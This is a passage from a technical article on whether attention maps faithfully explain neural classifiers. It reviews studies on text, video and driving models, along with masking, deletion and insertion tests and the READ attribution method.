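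For many texts the search came close to the maximum JSD, even when the original attention was concentrated on a few words. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the model had labelled a patient as diabetic, moving the attention changed the output, probably because a few words are very strong signs of the disease.

The limit of 0.01 on the change in probability is looser when the model is confident. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the odds and moves the underlying score by 0.70, while a change of the same size from 0.50 moves the score by only 0.04. Some of the alternatives may therefore have changed the score considerably with little effect on the probability.

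Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review it was 0.006. The output changed just as little for many other texts, including some in which one word had held most of the attention. Shuffling involves no search, so these results can't be attributed to a clever optimiser. The shuffling resembles the random reset in the soccer experiment, after which the model still answered "tennis swinging".

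### Why the encoder matters

If attention shows which words matter, it should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly and the attention stays fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the average tau for each of the two labels.

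| Task | Recurrent encoder | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| SST (sentiment of film-review sentences) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB (sentiment of whole film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |

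The "plain averaging" models encode each word separately but still learn attention weights, and these weights agree with the gradients far better.

Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the difference by mixing the words together before the attention weights them. The heatmap then shows, for a single word, the weight of a vector that describes many words. For example, if two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the average (0.9, 0.1), and swapping the weights gives (0.1, 0.9). If the encoder first replaces each vector with 60% of itself and 40% of the other, the vectors become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The same weights then give (0.58, 0.42) before the swap and (0.42, 0.58) after it, so swapping them changes the average only a fifth as much.

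*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found the same pattern by erasing attention weights. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. This test is more lenient because it checks only whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states by importance, whatever those states contain.

Serrano and Smith found mixed results. In recurrent models that put attention on sentences, erasing the most attended sentence usually had a larger effect than erasing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither erasure changed the label. They put this down partly to duplicate evidence, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. They then erased weights from highest to lowest until the label changed, and compared this order with one based on gradients. In every model with an encoder, the gradient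 order changed the label sooner for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

They also varied how much of the surrounding text the encoder mixes into each word's representation. The label changed after far fewer erasures with a convolutional encoder, which combined each word with two neighbours on either side, than with a recurrent one. It changed after fewer still in models without an encoder, where attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better.

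Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the mixing directly. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text, so it is near 1 when the states point the same way. For an ordinary LSTM on 20 Newsgroups, it was 0.77. Training an LSTM with a penalty on conicity lowered it to 0.15, close to the 0.13 of randomly directed vectors, while accuracy fell by about 2.5 points. With more distinct states, shuffling the attention changed the output much more, and fewer of the most attended states had to be erased to change the label. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary model and 3.1% in the model trained with the penalty.

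This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different encoders, because both models were LSTMs and differed mainly in the penalty. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes related work that ties each hidden state more closely to its own word during training.

Mohankumar and colleagues also criticise Kendall's tau for giving every pair of words equal weight. A text of 115 words, the average length in 20 Newsgroups, has 6,555 pairs, and most of them compare two words that hardly matter. On that dataset they found a Pearson correlation, which depends more on the few large values, of 0.72 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.96 after training with the penalty. The figures of 0.08 and 0.13 therefore exaggerate how badly attention did on the most important words. Jain and Wallace had anticipated the criticism and replied that noise from unimportant words should also have lowered the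 figures for plain averaging. The correlation depends on the encoder by either measure.

### How far this applies to video

In the text models the recurrent network comes before the attention, but in the soccer model it comes after. Before the attention, only the wide receptive fields of GoogLeNet's cells mix information from different parts of a frame. This is closer to Serrano and Smith's convolutional encoder than to a recurrent one, but their encoder combined only five words out of a hundred or more, a much smaller share than the part of the frame that affects one GoogLeNet cell. The soccer maps probably fall between those of the convolutional and recurrent text models, though Sharma and colleagues did not report how similar the 49 feature vectors were.

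*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tested models that detect the spread of breast cancer in microscope slides on which experts had marked the tumour. A model that describes each patch separately before averaging scored 93.2 out of 100 for how well its attention picked out tumour patches. TransMIL, in which the patches exchange information first, scored 28.2, although it was slightly better at classifying whole slides. The two models' attention maps are calculated differently, so the exchange of information may not explain the whole gap.

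There is also a limit on what any change of attention can do within a frame. If a share δ of the attention moves, and D is the largest distance between any two of the frame's feature vectors, then

‖new glimpse − old glimpse‖ ≤ δD

When all the regions have similar features, D is small, and even moving all the attention hardly changes the glimpse. The soccer search changed the answer, so the features of the cells in that clip must have differed enough to affect it.

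The soccer model's memory could also lead it to give the same answer under different attention. The memory starts with features from the whole clip and keeps some features from earlier frames, so shuffling the weights in one frame could leave the answer unchanged even if the 49 vectors were completely different from one another.

### Attention as part of a trained model

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that Jain and Wallace set the attention weights by hand, whereas a model computes them with parameters it learned together with the rest of its layers. No trained model therefore produced the alternative heatmaps. Jain and Wallace also set the weights separately for each text, which gives their search for alternatives a lot of freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so 178 weights can vary freely, and the search has to keep only one number, the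 probability of a positive review, nearly constant.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention may provide one explanation of an answer even if another exists. This is reasonable if an explanation only has to be plausible. But they accept that requiring a single explanation makes sense if high attention is supposed to show what led the model to its answer, which is how people usually read a heatmap.

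Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models need attention at all by training a version that gives every hidden state equal weight. The F1 score on 20 Newsgroups fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped that dataset and AG News from later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The most striking correlation in Jain and Wallace's results therefore comes from a task in which attention hardly helped.

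By this standard, UCF-11 would also be a doubtful test case, because the soccer model beat average pooling by only one point. However, the model's answer on the soccer clip did change when the attention changed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies without manipulation. The heatmaps stayed similar on SST but varied widely for patients labelled as not diabetic, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives for those patients less surprising. However, heatmaps that depend on the random starting point are hard to defend as explanations.

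To check whether attention weights carry information about the words themselves, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The first two rows of the table show results for the full LSTM, and the rest show results for the simpler model with different attention weights.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
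| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful to the simpler model than the weights it learned for itself, so they were not arbitrary. The "adversary" is a complete alternative model, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to give the same outputs as the original from different attention. For each text, its loss is

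TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original model. KL is a measure of how far the two sets of attention weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards the difference. One set of parameters now has to work for every text. For the same change in output, the adversaries could not move the attention as far as Jain and Wallace's search had. On three of the four datasets the adversary's weights were also much worse guides for the simpler model.

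Yet the adversaries largely succeeded. On IMDB, one reached an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original model's. So even under the stricter test, a model can classify reviews about as well with very different heatmaps.

The stricter test also has a weakness. Because the adversary retrains the encoder too, it can move the useful information to the hidden states of other words and attend to those. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, provide evidence that this happens. They measured how much information the hidden states at each attention rank carry about the model's output, and compared the ranking by information with the ranking by attention. In recurrent models with the kind of attention used in these studies, the two rankings agreed closely,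 with an average weighted tau of 0.92. In adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, the figure fell by at most 0.09. So the adversaries attended to different words, but their attention still tracked how informative the hidden states were.

Much of the dispute is about which model is being tested. Retraining shows whether another model of the same type could give the same answers with different attention. Finding out what one trained model relies on requires keeping its encoder and final layer frozen, as Jain and Wallace did in their search. However, such a search may use attention the model would never produce.

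### Does the objection apply to the soccer search?

Sharma and colleagues adjusted the location weights instead of the attention weights, so the attention still came from the model's memory through the usual formula. This meets the objection only in form, because a single block of frames has enough location weights to produce almost any attention pattern, and the adjusted weights never had to work on another clip.

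That matters little if the conclusion is only about this clip, but it matters more for the claim that the model had generally learned to look in the wrong places. Location weights that correct the model's answer on this clip might cause errors on many others.

To test the general claim, researchers could fit a single new set of location weights to half of the 103 misclassified test videos and half of the 522 correctly classified ones, keeping everything else frozen, and then run the model on the other halves. If the new weights corrected many of the mistakes in the held-out videos and spoiled few of the right answers, the fault would lie in how the model attends to videos generally, not just in one clip.

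Chraki and colleagues do something similar during training. They add a second attention module that uses the same patch features and final classifier as the main one. It learns to stay close to the main attention while lowering the score of the correct label. Because the modules share everything else, any difference between their predictions comes from the attention. The second module learns across the whole dataset, which avoids fitting the attention to one image. However, the classifier learns alongside both modules, so the method cannot show how an already trained classifier would respond.

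### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and notes that most early studies tested classifiers rather than models that generate text. A common position is to treat a heatmap as a hypothesis. Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention to suggest what a model might rely on, then intervening to check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise reads Wiegreffe and Pinter as treating attention as one of several possible explanations, and it accepts that a model's output does not determine its attention.

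Researchers agree less on whether a map has to be faithful to be useful. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that maps of image classifiers can benefit people even when the maps are not strictly faithful. They filter out weak attention and compare the resulting maps with records of where people looked in photographs of buildings. Filtering raised the average correlation with human gaze from 0.41 to 0.45, a small gain compared with the variation between photographs. Because agreement with human gaze is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, they test faithfulness separately.

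Some recent models pass an erasure test. *CVTA* (2026) describes a model that predicts medical measurements taken at irregular times. Erasing the three variables with the most attention raised its squared error by 0.0417 on average, and erasing the three with the least had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the attention is faithful. The result shows that attention separates important variables from unimportant ones on average, but attention in Serrano and Smith's recurrent models also did better than random on that kind of comparison. It fell short when compared with another ranking, and *CVTA* compares only the top and bottom of the attention ranking.

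The opposite of Jain and Wallace's result also occurs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models and found that their attention patterns often agreed closely while removing parts of the input affected the models differently. The two models in the three-region soccer example are an extreme case, because only one of them needs the line.

Mixing is a greater problem in transformers, which are now the dominant models. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) points out that each layer mixes the vectors further, so it is unclear whether a vector in a late layer still stands for one word.

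### Running both searches on one clip

The two searches are more informative together than separately. In the three-region example, moving the attention to the legs corrected both models, but the reverse search can distinguish between them.

In the first model, the margins for tennis are +0.1 for the line, +2 for the grass and −3 for the legs, and the original overall margin is +0.17. Attention of 0 on the line, 0.634 on the grass and 0.366 on the legs gives the same overall margin, so the probabilities would not change even though the heatmap would no longer show the line. In the second model, the margins are +3, +0.1 and −3, and the original overall margin is +1.82. Keeping that overall margin requires at least 0.59 of the attention on the line, so the line stays the brightest region in every attention pattern that preserves it.

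For this to work, the search has to hold the probabilities steady, not just the label. Putting all the attention on the grass in the second model gives a margin of +0.1, so the label is still tennis, but the probability of tennis falls from 86% to 52%.

For a real clip there are four possible outcomes:

| | The search finds attention that gives the chosen new label | The search finds none |
|---|---|---|
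| **Very different attention keeps the probabilities** | The answer can change with the attention, but it did not require the original bright regions to be bright | The evidence for the answer is in most regions, or reaches the classifier without passing through the attention |
| **Only similar attention keeps the probabilities** | The answer requires attention close to the original, which is the best result for the heatmap | Attention affects the model's confidence, but not enough to produce that label, or one of the searches has failed |

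The bottom right outcome, where both searches fail, should be rare. If no attention pattern could change the label, every pattern would keep it, and a search that only had to preserve the label would succeed immediately. The two failures are compatible only because one search must reach a particular new label and the other must keep the probabilities almost constant. When both fail, the sensible first step is to rerun them from other starting points.

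Even if the reverse search succeeds, the bright region may have contributed to the original answer, because changes in attention elsewhere may have made up for losing it.

The soccer clip probably belongs in the top left. Its label changed under the location-only search but stayed the same after the random reset. The reset is only a crude form of the reverse search, because the probabilities after it are unknown. A direct test would look for the smallest total attention on the line cells that keeps the original probabilities. If that total were nearly zero, the model did not need to attend to the lines to answer "tennis swinging", though their features could still have reached it by other routes.

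## Removing parts of the video to see what the answer depends on

Both attention searches change how much weight each region gets without changing the pixels. A more direct way to test a heatmap is to hide part of the video.

### Hiding pixels or removing attention

If the soccer model's attention on the white lines were set to zero, their features could still reach the classifier through the starting memory and the neighbouring grid cells. Blanking the lines in every frame blocks those routes too, because the model computes everything from the pixels.

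Covering a boundary line with a black strip of exactly the same shape still shows where the line was. Blanking would also shift the attention, as a background swap would.

The altered clip's unfamiliar look is a more serious difficulty, because it can lower a model's confidence even when no evidence is missing. When Vasu and colleagues ran classifiers trained on 224 by 224 pixel frames on 512 by 512 frames, confidence on the unaltered clips fell from 0.855 to 0.215. An unchanged answer after masking is therefore easier to interpret than a changed one. It means that neither the missing region nor the odd-looking patch had much effect, unless the two effects cancelled out.

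### Masking the bright areas of a driving model's map

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested attention maps from a model that steers a car. A camera behind the windscreen supplies the video, and a convolutional network turns each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 cells with 64 features per cell. As in the soccer model, an LSTM and a softmax produce attention weights that sum to one over the grid. The weights depend on the previous hidden state and the current frame. The model outputs how sharply the car should turn rather than a label, and it learned to do this from recordings of human drivers.

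The model differs from ordinary soft attention only in that it does not add the cells' features together after multiplying them by the cells' weights. The LSTM therefore receives all 200 weighted vectors, which preserve each feature's location. In the paper's preprint, Kim and Canny write that this change significantly improved accuracy.

They used about 16 hours of California driving data from the companies Comma.ai and Udacity and from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley (HCE). Attention made little difference to the steering error on the two larger datasets. On Comma.ai's test video, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on the strength of the attention penalty, against 2.58 for the same model without attention. On Udacity's, it was between 4.15 and 4.19, against 4.15. Attention clearly helped only on the HCE data, about an hour of highway driving, where the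 average error was between 1.18 and 1.25 degrees, against 1.57.

Kim and Canny then filtered the attention maps:

1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the frame and smooth it.
2. Scatter 500 points over the map at random, with more points where the attention is higher. Do this across a run of consecutive frames, with time as a third dimension.
3. Group the points that lie close together, using a clustering algorithm that discards isolated points. Each group is a "blob".
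4. In each frame, draw the tightest outline without dents around the blob's points.
5. Mask the area inside the outline, run the model again and measure how much worse its steering prediction becomes.
6. Keep the blob on the heatmap if the prediction suffers, and erase it otherwise.

Kim and Canny describe the masking in step 5 in two ways. In the introduction, they say that masking a blob means setting its attention weights to zero, but in the method section they say that it means setting every pixel inside the outline to zero. They almost certainly masked the pixels, so the model received road scenes with black polygons in them. In their discussion, they write that they "may consider" masking a region's features, because this would avoid running the convolutional network again for every blob. Zeroing the attention weights would also have avoided those runs, so the remark only makes sense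 if they had masked the pixels.

By this test, 62% of the blobs on Comma.ai and 58% on the HCE data had no real effect on the steering. Kim and Canny call these blobs spurious and suggest that they arise because attention has to let through anything that might matter, and the later layers then determine whether it does. For example, trees and bushes often stand where road signs do, so the model has to attend to the foliage to rule out a sign. A high weight would then mark a region that might matter, even if it turns out not to affect the steering.

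This result is a strong reason for caution when reading attention maps on video. For more than half of the bright areas in these maps, the model steered just as well when that area was removed. The black polygons cannot explain this, because an unfamiliar shape on the road should make unimportant areas look important rather than hide the ones that matter.

Other features of the test could inflate the percentages. Kim and Canny masked one blob at a time, so if the left and right lane markings were each enough to steer by, both would count as spurious. They also don't say how large an effect had to be to count as real. They measured the loss of accuracy instead of the change in the model's output. Suppose the human driver turned the wheel by 2 degrees and the model predicted 3. If masking a blob changes the prediction to 1 degree, the error is still one degree, so the blob looks spurious although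 the prediction moved by two degrees.

Kim and Canny masked only bright areas of the map, so the test also doesn't show whether the dark areas matter. Masking polygons of the same size in areas with little attention would have shown whether bright areas matter more often than others. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the map is a useful shortlist or little better than chance, even though about 40% of blobs had an effect.

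In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) added ordinary soft attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving model that receives a drawn bird's-eye view of the road instead of camera images. The maps were similarly overcrowded, covering almost everything that could matter, and the predicted path became less accurate. Forcing the attended features through a narrow bottleneck made the maps much sparser and the path slightly more accurate than the original model's.

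Edits to a drawn scene can look more natural than black polygons. Kim and Bansal could delete the other vehicles or turn a red light green and still have an ordinary traffic scene. In one example, the attention moved from the vehicles ahead to a stop sign after they deleted the vehicles. But their examples don't show how the edits changed the planned path. Their model also receives the road layout by a second route that bypasses the attention, much like the soccer model's starting memory. They warn of this problem in another group's driving model, where the whole input bypassed the attention.

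### Deletion and insertion scores

Masking blobs one at a time misses regions that duplicate each other's evidence, and the result depends on a threshold. Deletion and insertion scores avoid both problems by removing or adding regions cumulatively and recording the classifier's confidence at every step. Vasu and colleagues take these scores from RISE, a 2018 method by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko for explaining image classifiers.

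To compute the deletion score, a program hides the regions of a clip one step at a time, from the brightest on the heatmap to the darkest, and records the probability the model gives its original label after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. A low score is good because it means the probability fell as soon as the brightest regions were hidden. The insertion score starts from a fully hidden clip and restores the regions in the same order, so a high score is good.

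In an invented example, a diving clip has four equal regions: the diver, the pool, the board and the crowd. The classifier gives "diving" a probability of 0.80 for the whole clip and relies mostly on the pool. Map A ranks the diver first and the pool second, Map B reverses those two, and both put the board third and the crowd last.

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
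| Map A, deletion | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The area is measured under straight lines joining the points, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. For map A's deletion curve, this gives 0.25 × (0.40 + 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.36. Map B does better on both scores, although most people would find map A more convincing because it highlights the diver.

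Cumulative removal also works for the toothbrushing clip, where the probability drops sharply only after the program has hidden both the mouth and its reflection. A map gets a good deletion score if it ranks both at the top, and a bad one if it ranks the mouth first and the reflection last.

The scores depend only on how the map ranks the regions. An attention map with 90% of its weight on one cell gets the same score as a nearly flat map with the same ranking, even though people would interpret the two heatmaps very differently.

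### Searching for a small mask that keeps the answer

Instead of testing a map that already exists, one can search for the regions that are enough for the answer. Vasu and colleagues do this for video with two masks, one for where and one for when. The "where" mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel of every frame, and it blends the original clip x with a heavily blurred copy x̃:

M·x + (1 − M)·x̃

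The "when" mask has one value per frame. If a frame's value is below 0.5, a copy of the nearest kept frame replaces it, so the movement stops while the objects stay visible. Vasu and colleagues also considered removing movement by shuffling the frames, which creates movements that never happened, or by blending them, which leaves ghost images.

The classifier stays frozen while the search adjusts both masks in 500 small steps to keep the probability of the classifier's own prediction high. A penalty keeps the masks small. For kitchen videos, the prediction has two parts, a verb and an object. The object's probability is meant to guide the "where" mask and the verb's probability the "when" mask, but measurements showed that each also strongly influences the other mask. Earlier methods penalised a mask for using either more or less than its allotted area. Vasu and colleagues penalise only the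 excess, and on the kitchen videos their "where" masks shrank to about a fifth of the allotted area.

They tested the masks on three datasets with two classifiers, a convolutional network called TSM and a transformer called TimeSformer. Their method had the lowest deletion score in eleven of the twelve comparisons (six for each type of mask). The exception was the "where" mask for TSM on Something-Something V2, a dataset of people handling objects. The table shows the "where" results for TSM on EPIC-Kitchens-55, a dataset of kitchen work filmed from the cook's viewpoint. Extremal Perturbation and STEP are earlier methods that search for a single mask.

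| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Pixels kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.18 | 0.41 | 50.4 |
| STEP | 0.23 | 0.57 | 66.1 |
| Same search with one mask | 0.22 | 0.59 | 21.1 |
| Separate "where" and "when" masks | 0.10 | 0.44 | 10.3 |

The new method does not lead on insertion, and Vasu and colleagues offer a proof that insertion favours larger masks. Take two masks that rank the pixels in the same order. The smaller covers a fraction a₁ of the clip and the larger a fraction a₂, and neither ranks the pixels it leaves out. Up to a₁ the two insertion curves are identical. Between a₁ and a₂ the larger mask keeps restoring useful pixels in the right order, so its curve rises with a slope of at least σ, while the smaller mask has run out of ranked pixels and its curve stays flat. The gap between the curves contains a triangle,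 so the larger mask's insertion score is higher by at least

½σ(a₂ − a₁)²

With masks covering 10% and 60% of the clip and a slope of 0.4, the advantage is at least 0.05. Deletion doesn't have this bias under the same assumptions, because once the smaller mask has hidden all the evidence, the probability is at its minimum and hiding more pixels can't lower it.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The smaller mask's curve has to stay flat until the last pixel is restored, even though some of the pixels restored earlier help when the larger mask restores them. Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that no real method meets their conditions exactly, and they also ran an experiment that doesn't need them. They built artificial masks by taking a fixed share of the pixels from the top of a gradient ranking and choosing the rest at random, then enlarged the masks from 5% to 60% of the clip.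 Insertion scores rose by 16% to 61%, while deletion scores improved by only 9% to 12%.

This is better evidence than the proof, but a larger mask of equal quality also ranks more of the useful pixels correctly, so part of its higher score may be justified. Mask size doesn't explain every result in the table, since Extremal Perturbation kept five times as many pixels as the new method but had a lower insertion score.

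On EGTEA Gaze+, another kitchen dataset, keeping only the pixels in the "where" mask preserved TSM's prediction in 99% of clips, but blurring those pixels and keeping the rest changed it in only 25%. So in most clips, the pixels in the mask were sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, as one would expect if kitchens contain many duplicate clues.

The "when" masks can also point to background bias. In five clips that TSM labelled "wash", the mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, and the model was still about 90% confident. It may have recognised washing from the sink or the running water. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by freezing the whole clip on a single frame and checking whether the model remains confident.

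### How this differs from the soccer search

Like location-only optimisation, the mask search works on one clip at a time, keeps the classifier frozen and follows the gradient of a probability. But Vasu and colleagues optimise the mask for the answer the model already gave, whereas Sharma and colleagues optimised the location for a different answer. The mask search therefore doesn't need the right label and works on any new clip. When it succeeds, it shows that the remaining pixels were enough for the model to give its original answer.

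The penalty on size is just as important, because without it the search could succeed by leaving the whole clip visible. The penalty makes the mask remove whatever the answer doesn't depend on. The soccer search had nothing comparable to keep its changes small, so its final attention pattern may include shifts that made no difference.

The soccer search cannot distinguish the two models in the three-region example. A search for the smallest mask that keeps "tennis" probable would select the grass in the first model and the line in the second, but a mask on the line would show only that the line was sufficient to keep "tennis" probable.

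Mask searches can also exploit quirks of the model. For example, a scatter of isolated pixels might keep the probability high for reasons unrelated to the objects in the clip. Vasu and colleagues reduce this risk by optimising a coarse mask, enlarging it and rewarding connected regions.

### Splitting a recurrent model's final state

Masking needs many runs of the model. For some recurrent models, a method called READ can calculate what each region contributed from a single run. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, apply it to VideoMamba, a video classifier that passes thousands of image patches in sequence through a state of fixed size. At each step the model shrinks the old state by some factor a and adds something new, b, from the current patch:

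hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The factors depend on the video, but for one particular clip they are just numbers. The final state is then a plain sum with one term for each patch:

h_T = Σₛ (aₛ₊₁ ⋯ a_T) bₛ

Suppose three patches add 4, 1 and 3, and every factor is 0.5. The state is 4 after the first patch, 3 after the second and 4.5 after the third. The first patch contributes 1 of the final 4.5, the second 0.5 and the third 3.

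READ multiplies each term by its effect on the score of the chosen label and adds the results over all the layers. The map therefore shows contributions, which can be negative, instead of weights. The split of the state is exact within each layer, but the step from there to the final score is approximate because later layers transform what earlier ones produced.

READ also holds fixed some quantities that depend on the video, including a gate that scales each layer's output. In a control experiment with 40 pairs of clips from each of two datasets, Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the model with the gate values copied from the other. The model gave the other clip's label in 88% of pairs on Something-Something V2 and 92% on Kinetics. When they instead copied the factors that control the state, the model gave the other clip's label in at most 2% of pairs. They take this result as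 support for READ, since it keeps the decisive gate at its true value. But READ does not trace which regions set the gate, so part of what determines the label may not appear on the map.

A similar split would be possible in the soccer model. An LSTM layer also multiplies its old cell state by a forget gate and adds something new. With the gates held at the values they took on the clip, the final cell state is a sum of one term for each frame and one for the starting memory. The last term would measure how much of the starting memory survives to the end of a block, which Sharma and colleagues did not report. (The term for each frame would still carry some earlier information, because what the LSTM writes depends on its previous hidden state.)

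### Scores beside maps that ignore the video

A map's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a worthless map would score. Trędowicz and colleagues include two controls that use neither the model nor the content of the clip. Centre is always brightest in the middle of the frame, and Random assigns its values by chance. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The "when" columns rank whole frames, and the "where" columns rank patches within each frame. COIN is a dataset of instructional videos.

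| Map | Something-Something V2: when | Something-Something V2: where | Kinetics: when | Kinetics: where | COIN: when | COIN: where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | −0.010 | 0.101 | −0.010 | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.009 |
| Random | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.024 | −0.029 | −0.018 | −0.032 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.281 | 0.049 | 0.241 | 0.063 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.205 | 0.074 | 0.236 | 0.138 | 0.250 |
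| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.451 | 0.139 | 0.536 | 0.253 | 0.564 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.364 | 0.144 | 0.433 | 0.298 | 0.467 |

Layer-CAM combines a layer's activity with gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real clip. MambaLRP passes the label's score backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs.

On the middle of three model sizes, MambaLRP is the best at ranking regions within a frame, ahead of READ by about 0.09 to 0.10 on all three datasets. READ ranks frames better on COIN and very slightly better on Kinetics. With the smallest model, MambaLRP also ranks frames better on both datasets. READ has a firmer advantage in memory. On the largest model, one version of READ needs 0.06 gigabytes more than an ordinary run, while a fast version of MambaLRP needs about 7 more.

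The controls matter most in tests that compare maps with boxes drawn by people. On 300 Something-Something V2 clips, Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often the brightest point of a frame's map fell inside a box around a hand or an object. It did so in 90% of frames for MambaLRP and 81% for READ. The figure for Centre was 70%, because people tend to film what they are handling in the middle of the picture. That equals Integrated Gradients and is better than Layer-CAM (66%), yet Centre's "where" scores in the table are far below those of both methods. A map can highlight the right objects without containing any information about the model, so the boxes that Li and colleagues drew from attention maps would be more convincing alongside a Centre control.

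Another check is whether a method's map changes with the label being explained. Trędowicz and colleagues compared each method's map for the predicted label with its map for the runner-up. The correlation was 0.32 for Integrated Gradients, 0.45 for READ, about 0.7 for MambaLRP and Layer-CAM, and 1.00 for Centre, whose map never changes. An attention map from the soccer model would also score 1.00, because the model computes the same weights whether the map is meant to explain "volleyball spiking" or "tennis swinging".

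### The pull of the first frame

Position can distort maps in time as well as in space. VideoMamba scans the patches in both directions, and the classifier takes its answer from the end of the backward scan. That scan reaches the first frame last, so the first frame's contribution to the state has had the least time to fade.

Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often each method ranked the first frame highest in 300 Kinetics clips of 16 frames each. Layer-CAM did so in 86.7% of clips, MambaLRP in 67.0%, READ in 28.0% and Integrated Gradients in 14.7%, compared with 6.2% expected by chance. On Something-Something V2 and COIN, READ's rate was close to chance.

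This alone doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. If the model's state retains more of the first frame, the model may rely on that frame more, and a faithful map should show it. A test on pure noise helps separate the two possibilities, since noise has no informative frames. On noise clips prepared as for Something-Something V2, MambaLRP's scores fell steadily from the first frame to the last (a correlation of −0.72), while READ's showed almost no trend (+0.07). On Kinetics, READ's scores also trended downward, but less strongly than MambaLRP's (−0.29 against −0.51). So some of the preference for the first frame comes from the order of the scan rather than the video.

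READ favours the first frame less often partly by design, because it divides each frame's score by a measure of how much any content in that position could contribute. This correction brought little benefit in the deletion and insertion tests on Kinetics, where READ and MambaLRP ranked frames almost equally well even though MambaLRP favoured the first frame much more often.

### What to put in the gap

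A comparison can reverse depending on what replaces the hidden pixels, or whether anything does. Trędowicz and colleagues ran their tests once with a mean colour in place of the hidden patches and once with those patches dropped from the sequence, which VideoMamba allows because it can process sequences of any length. They compared two settings of READ that differ in how strongly the method dims areas where its layers disagree. On Kinetics, with the same model and clips, the weaker setting ranked regions within frames better when a mean colour filled the gaps (a standardised difference of +5.2) but worse when the patches were dropped (−3.1).

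Dropping patches avoids grey shapes but has other side effects. It shortens the sequence, so the state has fewer steps in which to fade, and it puts patches that were far apart in the video next to each other.

Filling in removed frames doesn't always make the model less accurate. On COIN, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the frames that READ or MambaLRP ranked highest and replaced the others with a mean colour. The classifier was sometimes more accurate than with the full clip, so the hidden frames must have lowered its accuracy more than the blank ones did.

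No filler is neutral, so the best protection is to use several and to hide a comparable region as a control. In the soccer clip, the white lines could be covered with grass copied from beside them, which leaves an ordinary-looking field without lines. The control would copy grass onto an equally large strip of plain grass. If covering or blurring the lines changed the label from "tennis swinging" to something else, but the control edit didn't, the unfamiliar look of the edited frames would be an unlikely explanation.

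## Hard attention: classifiers that receive only the chosen regions

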